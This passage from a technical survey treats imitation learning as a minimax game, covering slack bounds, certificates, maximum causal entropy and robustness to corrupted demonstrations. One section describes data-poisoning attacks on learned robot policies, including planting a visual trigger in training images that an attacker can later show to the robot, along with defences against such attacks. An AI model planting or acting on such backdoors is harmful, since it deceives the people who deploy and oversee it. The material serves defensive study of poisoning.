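Requiring an exact match to the recorded averages makes the premise false for almost every record. Suppose the demonstrator takes a certain action with probability 0.8. In a record of 100 independent demonstrations, the chance that exactly 80 show the action is about 10 per cent, and any other count excludes the true policy. With 10,000 demonstrations, the chance of exactly 8,000 is about 1 per cent, so more data make the problem worse. In about 46 per cent of records of 100, the action appears more than 80 times, and a learner that predicts it gets a certificate below its true loss of 0.2.

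The remedy is to let the adversary miss each recorded average by a small amount, the *slack*. Chen and colleagues' definition allows any convex constraint set and gives exact matching only as an example, so the theorem still applies. If feature $k$ has slack $\varepsilon_k$, the version of the game with a weight $w_k$ on each feature gains the term $\sum_k\varepsilon_k|w_k|$, which penalises large weights. Statisticians call such a penalty *regularisation* and often add it simply because it works well, but here it follows from the uncertainty in the record. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if using it lowers the worst-case loss by more than the penalty adds.

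With the squared penalty that Bashiri and colleagues put on the weights, the optimal value of the objective becomes a certificate only when we add the true policy's squared mismatch with the record, divided by $2\lambda$. We therefore still need a bound on that mismatch.

Doko and colleagues offer optional slack for demonstrations that come from the demonstrator's own runs. They set it to a multiple of the smallest mismatch that any policy can achieve, so it is zero if some policy matches the record exactly. This rule doesn't involve the number of demonstrations or give a value for $\alpha$.

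### Working out the slack

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

If a demonstrator choosing between two actions takes one of them in 80 of 100 independent demonstrations, the slack at 95 per cent confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$) is 0.136. The constraint set then contains every policy that takes that action with a probability between 0.664 and 0.936. The learner predicts the action, the adversary chooses 0.664, and the certified zero-one loss is 0.336. The weight on this feature is 1, so the penalty equals the slack and accounts for the whole gap between the observed error rate of 0.2 and the certified loss.

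If an attacker may have replaced 5 in 100 demonstrations after they were drawn, the slack grows by 0.05, because the replacements can move the observed frequency by at most that much.

| Demonstrations | Possibly replaced | Slack | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.336 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.186 | 0.386 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.214 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.064 | 0.264 |

More data reduce the sampling error but not the share of demonstrations the adversary can replace. If the adversary can always replace 5 per cent and the observed frequency stays at 0.8, the certificate never falls below 0.25. If the adversary may have replaced 17 or more of 100 demonstrations, the set of possible demonstrators includes one who chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the certificate is one half, no better than with no record.

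Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use but gives a somewhat looser bound than necessary. An exact binomial calculation would lower the first certificate from 0.336 to about 0.29. The independence requirement is harder to avoid. Successive decisions in one run depend on each other, so $n$ should usually count runs. The 1,200 samples from the two-minute drive come from a single run, so $n=1$ and the slack is 1.36. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so a constraint with that much slack excludes nothing.

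With several features, all the constraints have to hold at once. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. With $k$ features, each constraint may therefore fail with probability at most $\alpha/k$, and the slack becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2k/\alpha)/(2n)}$. With 100 demonstrations, the slack rises from 0.136 for one feature to 0.190 for 33, 0.230 for a thousand and 0.296 for a million.

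Detailed features tend to have small averages, so the slack can be larger than the averages themselves, even though using a million features only about doubles it. On the 9 by 9 grid, 5,184 frequencies describe a policy, and at any one step the average cell-and-move combination has a probability of about 0.003. The slack with 100 demonstrations is 0.247. Reducing it to 0.003 would take more than 600,000 demonstrations under Hoeffding's inequality, or roughly 10,000 under a sharper inequality for rare events, which is still a lot for a toy grid. Fisher consistency relies on features this detailed, so it is far from a guarantee for a small record.

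Chen and colleagues' camera experiment used 33 features and 23 training sequences. If we treat the sequences as independent and scale each feature's average to lie between 0 and 1, the slack at 95 per cent confidence is 0.395 in either direction. The theorem could therefore have guaranteed very little about the camera's accuracy beforehand, though the camera may well have followed the games as accurately as they measured.

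Useless features also weaken the guarantee. In the three-position example with the middle chosen in 80 of 100 demonstrations, measuring the mean position as well raises the certificate from 0.336 to 0.348. The designer should choose the features before looking at the record, because otherwise the union bound has to cover every feature the designer might have picked.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

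A certificate can be valid but useless. With no constraints, for example, the true policy is certain to be in the set, but the learner has not used the record.

Nor does the theorem show that the learner is close to the best possible predictor. Statistical guarantees usually bound the *excess loss*,

$$L(\hat\pi,\pi)-\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\pi),$$

where the minimum is over all the policies that the learner might have used. The game's certificate bounds the first term alone. The two kinds of bound can give very different pictures of the same record. If the action appears in 80 of 100 demonstrations, its true probability is above one half at 95 per cent confidence, so no predictor can beat one that always predicts it. The excess loss is zero, while the absolute loss could be as high as 0.336. Now suppose the demonstrator in the three-position example always picks the middle, but the learner knows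 only the mean. It picks the middle a third of the time and loses 2/3, exactly as certified. The best predictor would lose nothing, so all of that loss is excess.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a robot on a hospital ward needs the absolute number, while an excess bound is more useful for deciding whether a different learning method would help.

A different problem arises when the learner must act in a new environment, for example when the record comes from summer roads and the learner will drive on ice. If the designer uses the summer averages as constraints on winter driving, those constraints will probably exclude the true policy, because a sensible driver slows down on ice. The designer could instead constrain only how the adversary would drive in summer. The true policy would then satisfy the constraints, but the adversary could do anything in situations that occur only in winter,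 so the certificate may be worthless.

Guarantees for changed environments therefore need an assumption about how large the change is. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the learner's drop in performance by how much the learner's transition probabilities differ from the demonstrator's. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan consider every distribution of states within a fixed distance of the demonstrator's path and train for the worst one. The record doesn't show what the demonstrator would do off the path, so they extrapolate from the slope of her policy along it. They assume the learner can obtain this slope, but few records of people would supply it.

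Another objection is that real demonstrators are not trying to hurt the learner. Chen and colleagues concede this but reply that assuming the worst gives Fisher consistency and the generalisation guarantee, and avoids unwarranted assumptions. They are right about the guarantee, which requires only that the true policy be in the set, however unlikely the worst policy is. Their claim about assumptions is too strong, since the choice of features, the independence of the runs and the known transition probabilities are all assumptions.

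The reply also doesn't address the downside of caution, such as the avoidable loss of 2/3 against a demonstrator who always picks the middle. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* raises the similar objection that planning for the worst possible reward can produce incorrect and overly pessimistic evaluations of a policy. It instead assigns probabilities to the possible rewards and balances average performance against performance in the bad cases. This is less cautious, but the result depends on the probabilities being about right.

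### Planted and corrupted demonstrations

The calculation with 5 replaced demonstrations is crude, but it does not understate how much an adversary could distort an average. Other researchers have asked whether a learner can do better by identifying which demonstrations to distrust.

This has a limit. Suppose a driver always turns the same way at one fork, which accounts for 10 per cent of the situations she meets. An adversary who can replace 5 per cent of the record can change half of her turns there, so that the record shows as many lefts as rights. A learner that picks one direction may be wrong every time it reaches the fork, which is an error rate of 10 per cent overall. If it tosses a coin instead, as in matching pennies, its expected error is 5 per cent. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem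 for single yes-or-no labels. If an adversary can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, a predictor that doesn't randomise cannot guarantee an error below $2\eta$, whereas randomised predictors can get arbitrarily close to $\eta$.

Klivans and colleagues take an approach close to the imitation game. An imagined adversary proposes the true labelling, which sets a limit on the learner's error. The limit depends on how much of the sample an enemy would have had to change to hide that labelling. The learner looks for predictions that stay within the limit for every labelling the adversary could propose. An earlier method by Blanc reached the same error but took too long to compute. Klivans and colleagues made it efficient, given a subroutine that finds the best-fitting labelling for any dataset. They assume that the learner also has unlabelled examples that the enemy hasn't tampered with,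 and they don't cover sequences of decisions.

Corruption also destroys information. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) proves that estimating a mean from $N$ samples, $k$ of them corrupted, is at least as hard as estimating it from $N-2k$ clean samples. For this problem, 100 samples with 45 corrupted are therefore no more useful than 10 clean ones.

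*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average log loss in behavioural cloning with a median. The method splits the recorded decisions at random into small batches, computes the average loss in each, and takes the median of those averages. If 5 of 100 decisions are corrupted and each batch holds five, the adversary can spoil at most 5 of the 20 batches, so the median stays within the range of the clean ones. The full version compares each candidate policy, batch by batch, with a rival policy chosen to make the candidate look as bad as possible.

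The theorem guarantees that the learned policy is close to the demonstrator's, provided that the learner chooses from a finite list of policies that includes the true one. One part of the error shrinks with more data, as in ordinary cloning, but another part is proportional to the fraction of decisions that are corrupted and doesn't shrink. The definition allows an adversary to corrupt up to half of the decisions, but the prescribed batch size is at most one third divided by the corrupted fraction, so it falls below a single decision once that fraction exceeds one third.

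In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 recorded decisions and up to 20 per cent of them corrupted, the method performed nearly as well as cloning did on clean data. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data, and in a test with 15 per cent corrupted, it still failed when given more data. But Liu, Tang and colleagues chose at random which decisions to corrupt, and replaced the recorded actions with extreme or random ones. An adversary who tailored the corruption to the method might do more damage.

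*Robust maximum entropy behaviour cloning* judges whole demonstrations rather than single decisions. Hussein, Crowe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to a number $M$ of demonstrations that the user trusts. For any choice of weights, they consider the most random policy that matches the weighted feature averages. They then choose the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible:

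$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\pi}\;H_w(\pi)\quad\text{subject to matching the weighted features},$$

where $H_w$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. Suppose two demonstrators turn left at a fork, a third turns right, and $M=2$. Keeping both lefts allows a policy with zero entropy. Keeping one left and the right gives an entropy of 0.69, so the method discards the right.

This has the form of a game, but the player choosing the weights helps the learner. Hussein and colleagues' derivation reduces the problem to jointly minimising the log loss over the weights and the policy. In effect, the method keeps the $M$ demonstrations that are easiest to fit with a single policy. This is optimistic because it assumes that the demonstrations that agree are the honest ones.

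The assumption worked in a 5 by 5 grid world. The method gave zero weight to an adversarial demonstration mixed with two correct ones, and to three random demonstrations mixed with two correct ones. It can ignore a random majority because random demonstrations don't agree with each other. The learned policy chose the right action 83 and 92 per cent of the time in these tests, compared with 100 per cent when it learned from only the two correct demonstrations. In two standard control problems, where the bad demonstrations had flipped actions, the method worked until they outnumbered the good ones. Then it did no better than random, like every method it was compared with.

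*Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, gives a fuller account and also applies the method to a robot making tea. An "adversarial" demonstration in that paper may come from a tired person who forgets the water. The user must know $M$. The optimisation isn't convex, so the program may choose the wrong set of demonstrations. Discarding whole demonstrations can also waste good data. *Divide and Repair* (2023) describes how to keep the acceptable parts of each one, and tests the method on a simulated moon landing.

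A learner that has a few demonstrations known to be clean doesn't have to assume that most of the others are. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) train a classifier to tell the clean set from the main record, and give more weight to the runs that look clean. They prove bounds on the absolute loss and the excess loss under clean data. Neither bound depends on how much of the record is corrupted, provided the cap on the weights is high enough. Their cap of 2 is high enough for a record that is up to half corrupted. In their simulations, the method kept over 80 per cent of its performance with up to 60 per cent of runs corrupted. They also report good results with every run corrupted, which the theory cannot explain, since the main record then contains no clean runs. The clean set was a fifth of the expert runs, which is more than many users would have.

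Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, produce a numerical guarantee, as the game does, but for learning from recorded rewards. They add noise during training so that changing a limited number of examples can only slightly change the probability of any resulting policy, a property known as *differential privacy*. If the total reward lies between 0 and $b$, then

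$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\epsilon}\bigl(J(\pi)-b\delta\bigr),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward after training on clean data, $J(\tilde\pi)$ is the expected reward after training on poisoned data, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much the changes can matter. With a negligible $\delta$ and $\epsilon=0.69$, the policy keeps at least half its reward. In their experiments, they could guarantee this much with up to 7 per cent of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for the best earlier method. The guarantee is relative to training on clean data, though. If that would have produced a poor policy, half its reward is not much comfort.

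Some attacks leave every recorded action correct. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) plant a visual mark in some of the images so that the learner associates it with particular actions. An attacker can later show the mark to the robot. Checking the recorded actions can't detect this attack, and a certificate from unmarked scenes doesn't apply because the mark changes the test environment. Checks for tampering also wouldn't catch a demonstrator who misleads the learner through her own play, because the record of her play is accurate.

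Newer robot policies can also accept demonstrations while in use, without retraining. *JEDI* (2026) presents one such system and warns that the system will also follow wrong or harmful demonstrations. It recommends controlling who can add demonstrations and keeping independent safety limits on the robot.

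## Logarithmic loss and maximum causal entropy

Log loss evaluates the probabilities a learner assigns to all possible outcomes, while zero-one and squared loss evaluate a single guess. Under log loss, the learner's best strategy against the worst-case demonstrator is to predict with the highest-entropy distribution that is consistent with the recorded demonstrations.

### Why the most uncertain prediction is the safest

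*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is. If $P$ gives outcome $x$ the probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(P)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

The entropy of $P$ is the expected log loss of a predictor who knows $P$ and predicts with it. Any other prediction has a larger expected loss against $P$. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

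Suppose the learner knows only that the demonstrator from the earlier example, who chooses among positions 0, 1 and 2, has a mean position of 1.2. The highest-entropy distribution with that mean gives the positions probabilities of 0.238, 0.323 and 0.438. Each probability is 1.356 times the one before, so the log losses at the three positions (1.434, 1.129 and 0.825) fall in equal steps. The average loss therefore depends only on the average position. With a mean of 1.2, it is 1.068 whether the demonstrator never chooses the middle position or chooses it four times in five.

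The general proof rests on the same observation. It appears in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, where Grünwald and Dawid trace the result back at least to Topsøe in 1979. Let $t(x)$ be the measured properties, $\tau$ their averages in the record, and $\Xi$ the set of distributions with those averages. Under mild conditions, $\Xi$ contains a distribution $P^*$ of exponential form, $p^*(x)=\exp(\alpha_0+\alpha\cdot t(x))$. For every $P$ in $\Xi$,

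$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln p^*(X)]=-\alpha_0-\alpha\cdot\tau=H(P^*),$$

so predicting with $p^*$ costs the same whichever member of the set is true. Two conclusions follow:

1. $P^*$ has the highest entropy in the set. The entropy of any $P$ in $\Xi$ is the smallest loss that a predictor can achieve against it, so it cannot exceed the loss of $p^*$, which is $H(P^*)$.
2. $p^*$ is the minimax prediction. The adversary can always propose $P^*$, against which every prediction loses at least $H(P^*)$, and $p^*$ never loses more than that.

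The game value is therefore the maximum entropy. The learner is allowed to predict with a distribution that contradicts the record, but the proof shows that it would gain nothing by doing so. Both players choose the same distribution, whereas their best strategies differed in the zero-one game with this mean.

The result also holds for most constraint sets with slack, although the loss is then no longer the same for every demonstrator. In the earlier example, one of two actions appeared in 80 of 100 demonstrations, which left its true probability between 0.664 and 0.936. The most uncertain value in that range is 0.664, so the learner should predict that instead of 0.8. Its expected loss is then at most 0.638, while predicting 0.8 could lead to an expected loss of 0.689.

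### Betting on the demonstrator

Log loss also determines how fast a gambler's money grows. Suppose a bookmaker pays three pounds for every pound staked on the position that the demonstrator chooses. A gambler who spreads all their money over the positions in proportions $b(x)$ multiplies it by $3b(x)$ in a round where the demonstrator chooses $x$. The long-run growth rate is the average of $\ln 3b(x)$, which is $\ln 3$ minus the expected log loss of $b$. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* that when every outcome pays the same odds, a gambler who knows only some constraints secures the best worst-case growth rate by betting in proportion to the maximum-entropy distribution.

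In the example, that rate is $1.099-1.068=0.030$, so the money grows by about 3 per cent a round and doubles roughly every 23 rounds, whichever demonstrator is real. Stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 also have a mean of 1.2, but they lose 9 per cent a round against a demonstrator who never chooses the middle.

If the odds differ between outcomes, they imply a probability distribution. The gambler should then choose, among the distributions that agree with the record, the one closest to the bookmaker's in relative entropy. *Process-Conditioned Investing with Incomplete Information using Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2011) extended this rule to investments made step by step as information arrives.

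### Using only what was known at the time

A demonstration interleaves actions with states that become known only as it proceeds. If the demonstrator is driving a car, for example, the car's next position often shows which way she steered. Given the whole sequence of states, her actions may therefore have almost no entropy, although nobody could have predicted them at the time.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore let each action depend only on the past:

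$$\pi(a_{1:T}\,\|\,s_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_{1:t},a_{1:t-1}).$$

The double bar denotes this *causal conditioning*, and causal entropy is the expected value of $-\ln\pi(a_{1:T}\,\|\,s_{1:T})$. They proved that, among all predictors that use only past information, the one with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss over the run. The adversary may propose any policy that matches the recorded feature expectations. The theorem also requires known transition probabilities.

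Causal entropy leaves out the randomness of the environment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the entropy of a whole run is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a run consists of a single choice between two actions, where the first leads to a known place and the second leads to one of two places, depending on a coin toss. Maximising the entropy of the whole run gives the second action a probability of 2/3, while maximising causal entropy gives it 1/2, because the coin toss is not the demonstrator's decision. The two methods agree when actions have certain outcomes.

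The theorem measures loss along the demonstrator's own run, so its guarantee is about prediction. For a learner that acts on the policy, the guarantee comes instead from Abbeel and Ng's argument about matching feature expectations, which holds only if the learner has the same body as the demonstrator and the record's averages are accurate.

### The softened maximum

Ziebart and his co-authors also showed how to compute this policy when the features add up over steps and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For given weights $w$, the program starts at the last step, with $V_{T+1}=0$, and works backwards:

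$$Q_t(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials acts as a softened maximum, and replacing it with an ordinary maximum would give the standard way to plan for the reward $w\cdot\phi$. For two actions with values 5 and 0, it gives 5.007, slightly more than the maximum. For two actions that both have value 0, it gives 0.69, so a state is worth more when it offers a choice between equally good actions.

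The program finds the weights much as in the game for general losses, and they are also the maximum-likelihood ones.

The recursion averages $V$ over the possible next states. An earlier method, which maximised the entropy of whole runs, used a softened maximum over next states as well as over actions, as though the demonstrator had some control over which state came next. For example, if one action earns 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another earns 1 for certain, the earlier method gives the first action a value of 2.76 and predicts it 85 per cent of the time. The causal recursion gives it a value of 0.5 and a probability of 38 per cent.

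Transport economists use the same equations to predict drivers' routes, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) explains. They assume that a random amount is added to each option's appeal and that the traveller takes the best option. The softened maximum is then the expected value of that best option. This derivation involves no adversary, so one can accept the formula without accepting minimax reasoning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the maximum entropy principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

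### Counting the options

Suppose a run begins with a choice between actions A and B. B ends the run, while A leads to a second choice between two further options, and all rewards are zero. The second choice has a value of $\ln 2$, so A is worth $\ln 2$ and B is worth zero. The probability of A is therefore

$$\frac{e^{\ln 2}}{e^{\ln 2}+e^{0}}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Each of the three possible runs gets a probability of 1/3, so A, which begins two of them, gets 2/3. This is the safest prediction for a learner that must predict the whole run, because its loss is $\ln 3=1.10$ whatever the demonstrator does. Giving A and B equal probability would raise the loss to $\ln 4=1.39$ whenever she chose A. But a learner that has to predict only the first action should give A a probability of 1/2. A gets 2/3 here because the loss includes the second decision, which only A leads to, so the higher probability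 isn't evidence that she prefers A.

This is a problem because the number of options often depends on how somebody drew the map. If A led to nine further options, its probability would rise to 0.9, even if they were adjacent lanes of one road. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the ratio between the probabilities of two runs depends only on their own rewards, not on which other runs are available. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) attributes implausible predictions of people's choices to it.

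Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the problem on people recruited online, who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. The exponential formula predicted that only 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. Their model, which gives less weight to routes that resemble many others, predicted 47.5 per cent. Its error was not statistically significant, but the group had only 37 people, too few to detect a modest error.

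A richer record helps only partly. If it shows that the demonstrator chose A half the time, a feature that counts choices of A gets a weight of $-\ln 2$, which lowers the predicted probability of A to 1/2. But on a map where A leads to four further options, the same weight gives a probability of 2/3 again.

*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) includes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of options at each junction. At full strength, the penalty cancels the bonus for choice and gives A a probability of 1/2 on both maps. More generally, Grünwald and Dawid note that entropy depends on a *base measure*, the reference against which it measures uncertainty. One base measure counts every run equally. A designer who thinks nine lanes are one road can choose another, but the record doesn't show which measure is right.

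Cycles make the problem worse, because they allow infinitely many runs. Suppose a driver at a junction can leave, with a reward of zero, or go round the block, with a reward of $-c$, and face the same choice again. A run with $n$ circuits has a relative weight of $e^{-cn}$, and these weights have a finite sum for any positive $c$. If there is a second block with the same reward, there are $2^n$ ways to make $n$ circuits, so the sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than $\ln 2$, about 0.69. When $c$ is 0.5, the recursion has no solution, although a driver who maximised her reward would leave at once. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) gives an example with two cycles through one state in which neither formulation it studies is feasible.

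The most uncertain distribution may still exist. If the record shows an average of one circuit per run, the driver leaves with probability 1/2 and takes each block with probability 1/4, which corresponds to a cost of 1.39. But a program that sets all weights to zero at the start begins at a point where there is no solution. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) describes this as a problem mainly during estimation, and avoids it by restricting which paths the model considers. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) illustrates that even when a solution exists, paths with several loops keep a small probability. A fixed horizon removes the infinite sum, but the many looping runs still have an influence.

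The method has worked on real roads despite these difficulties. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used a network with 200 million states and removed trips with loops from the data. On a smaller set of cities, the best maximum-entropy model predicted a driver's exact route 50.1 per cent of the time, against 48.5 per cent for the best margin-based model. A hybrid, which uses the softened maximum for a limited number of steps and then follows the highest-reward path, reached 50.3 per cent.

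### A helicopter, a chase and a mechanic

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. They made five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They then learned a cost function from these demonstrations, computed the best controller for it, and measured that controller's performance under the true cost.

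Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The controller from the maximum causal entropy model was at least as good as the demonstrations, and often better. The fitted policy has the same expected cost as the demonstrations, and in this problem it consists of the best controller for the learned cost plus random noise, so removing the noise can only lower the cost. Like the later highway test by Bashiri and colleagues, the experiment tests the learned weights, not the cautious prediction.

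Two other simulations did measure prediction. In the first, three agents chased or avoided each other on a 4 by 4 grid where moves could fail. The learner saw five runs of 40 steps and predicted a sixth. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently had a lower log loss than the earlier method, which treats chance outcomes as partly chosen. In the second, a mechanic tested and replaced parts until a car started. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even when it had a tenth as much data. In both simulations, a program generated the behaviour by adding randomness to good plans, which suits the causal model because it assumes noisy but purposeful decisions.

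### Other losses have other entropies

The entropy of a distribution is the smallest log loss that a predictor can achieve against it. Replacing log loss with any other loss $L$ gives a *generalised entropy*,

$$H_L(P)=\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_P[L(X,a)],$$

where $a$ is the learner's answer. Grünwald and Dawid proved that, under broad conditions, the adversary's best choice is the distribution with the highest generalised entropy. For the demonstrator with a mean position of 1.2, four losses give four different solutions. The *Brier score* in the table is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened (1 for the chosen position and 0 for the others). For squared loss, the learner may now answer with any number, including one between positions.

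| Loss | Generalised entropy | Worst demonstrator | Learner's answer | Game value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\sum p\ln p$ | 0.238, 0.323, 0.438 | the same probabilities | 1.068 |
| Brier score | $1-\sum p^2$ | 0.233, 0.333, 0.433 | the same probabilities | 0.647 |
| Zero-one | $1-\max p$ | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Squared | variance | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

With log loss and the Brier score, the best answer to a known distribution is that distribution, so finding the worst demonstrator also gives the learner's best strategy. With zero-one loss, finding the worst demonstrator is not enough, because choosing the middle and choosing position 2 do equally well against it. A learner that always chose the middle would be wrong every time against a demonstrator who never did. Only one mixture of the two choices guarantees a loss of 0.6.

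Log loss is also the only one of the four that becomes infinite when something predicted to have zero probability happens. If the mean position were 1.8, the cautious prediction under the Brier score would give position 0 zero probability, although a demonstrator with that mean could choose it one time in ten. Under log loss, the cautious prediction gives some probability to every outcome that the constraints allow.

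Bashiri and colleagues applied this theory to imitation and proved that when the two players choose probabilities for whole runs and the loss is logarithmic, the solution of their distributionally robust game is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For any other loss, if the game has an equilibrium, the adversary's policy maximises the corresponding generalised entropy. Their proof that an equilibrium exists covers losses that are linear in each player's probabilities. Log loss isn't linear in this way, so they used the exponential form directly. Because the theorem concerns probabilities of whole runs, a learner in a random environment still needs the causal version.

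### Objections to minimax reasoning

Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend either maximum entropy or minimax. Their theorem shows that the two give the same answer, so it justifies maximising entropy only to someone who already accepts planning for the worst case.

One reason to reject the cautious prediction is that some demonstrators are more plausible than others. A Bayesian learner gives each possible demonstrator a *prior* probability and predicts with the average. If it spreads its belief evenly over the demonstrators with a mean of 1.2, it predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected loss under its own prior is 1.055, slightly below the 1.068 of the cautious prediction, but its loss against a demonstrator who never chooses the middle is 1.194. Caution therefore adds 0.013 to the average loss and removes 0.125 from the worst-case loss, which seems worthwhile unless the learner has strong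 reasons to trust its prior. Under a prior concentrated on one kind of demonstrator, caution would add more to the average loss.

The worst case may also be a demonstrator whom nobody could predict well, and guarding against her can leave the learner with a large excess loss against a more predictable one. Grünwald and Dawid therefore also study a game in which the learner minimizes its worst-case excess loss. In the example, the maximum-entropy prediction can have an excess loss of up to 0.57. A prediction of about 0.21, 0.37 and 0.41 reduces that maximum to 0.47, but its worst-case total loss is higher.

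The conflict with *Bayesian updating*, the rule for revising probabilities when new information arrives, is harder to resolve. Grünwald and Dawid credit Seidenfeld and Uffink with pointing it out for maximum entropy. They concede that their generalisation has the same conflict, which one of their referees said they had extended to a more abstract and general setting.

A small example shows how the conflict can arise. The learner starts with the cautious prediction for a mean of 1.2, then finds out that the demonstrator did not choose position 0 on this occasion. Bayesian updating rescales the two remaining probabilities to 0.424 for the middle and 0.576 for position 2. Solving the game afresh instead gives 1/2 for each, because a demonstrator with a mean of 1.2 might choose the middle between 0 and 80% of the time on such occasions. This new prediction has a loss of 0.693, while the loss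 of the Bayesian prediction could be as high as 0.796.

The answers differ because solving the game again lets the adversary replace the demonstrator halfway through, which can't happen with a real demonstrator. A learner can avoid the conflict by keeping to its original plan, which already includes the updated prediction. The causal recursion does this, since it computes the policy for every step before the run begins. But the plan's guarantee covers only the loss over the whole run, so its worst-case loss over the remaining steps may not be the smallest possible. Solving the game again doesn't secure both guarantees either. If the learner first predicts whether the demonstrator will choose position 0 and then switches to 1/2, its total expected loss can reach 1.153, above the original bound of 1.068.

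## Letting the adversary choose the reward or the environment

The other imagined adversary, the judge, accepts the demonstrator's behaviour as it is and chooses the reward for comparing her with the learner.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng did not describe their method as a game, but it has the form of one. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the judge may choose any $w$ of length at most 1 and wins the amount by which the demonstrator outscores the learner. The judge's best choice points straight from the learner's feature expectations to hers:

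$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\,w\cdot\bigl(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\bigr)=\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2.$$

The judge wins the distance between the two, so a learner that makes this distance small cannot lose much under any weights.

The program finds such a learner by alternating between the players. Suppose the features are the shares of time in the middle and right lanes, the demonstrator has (0.5, 0.5), and the learner's first policy has (0.9, 0.1). The judge's weights then reward the right lane and penalise the middle one. The program plans the best policy for that reward, which stays in the right lane throughout and has (0, 1). Neither policy matches the demonstrator, but if the learner randomly picks one before each run, choosing the first with probability 5/9 and the second with probability 4/9, its averages are exactly (0.5, 0.5). In larger problems the program keeps adding policies. Each time, it sets the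 weights in the direction from the closest mixture's averages so far to the demonstrator's, and it stops when the distance between the two is small enough.

This learner spends nearly half its runs entirely in the right lane, which the demonstrator may never have done. The difference doesn't affect the reward if the reward depends only on the two shares.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at most like $k\log k$, where $k$ is the number of features. Their guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's, so the learner can't do much worse than the demonstrator or much better.

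### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows which way each feature counts. If speed is good and collisions are bad, the designer can define "speed" and "absence of collisions" so that more of either is better. The judge must then choose weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner chooses a mixture $\psi$ of deterministic policies, and the game value is

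$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\;w\cdot\bigl(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\bigr).$$

Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations, averaged per step, are (0.5, 0.5), and policy A's are (0.7, 0.6). A's reward exceeds hers by $0.2w_1+0.1w_2$, which equals $0.1+0.1w_1$ because the weights add up to 1. The judge minimizes this lead by putting all the weight on the second feature, and the learner still beats the demonstrator by 0.1.

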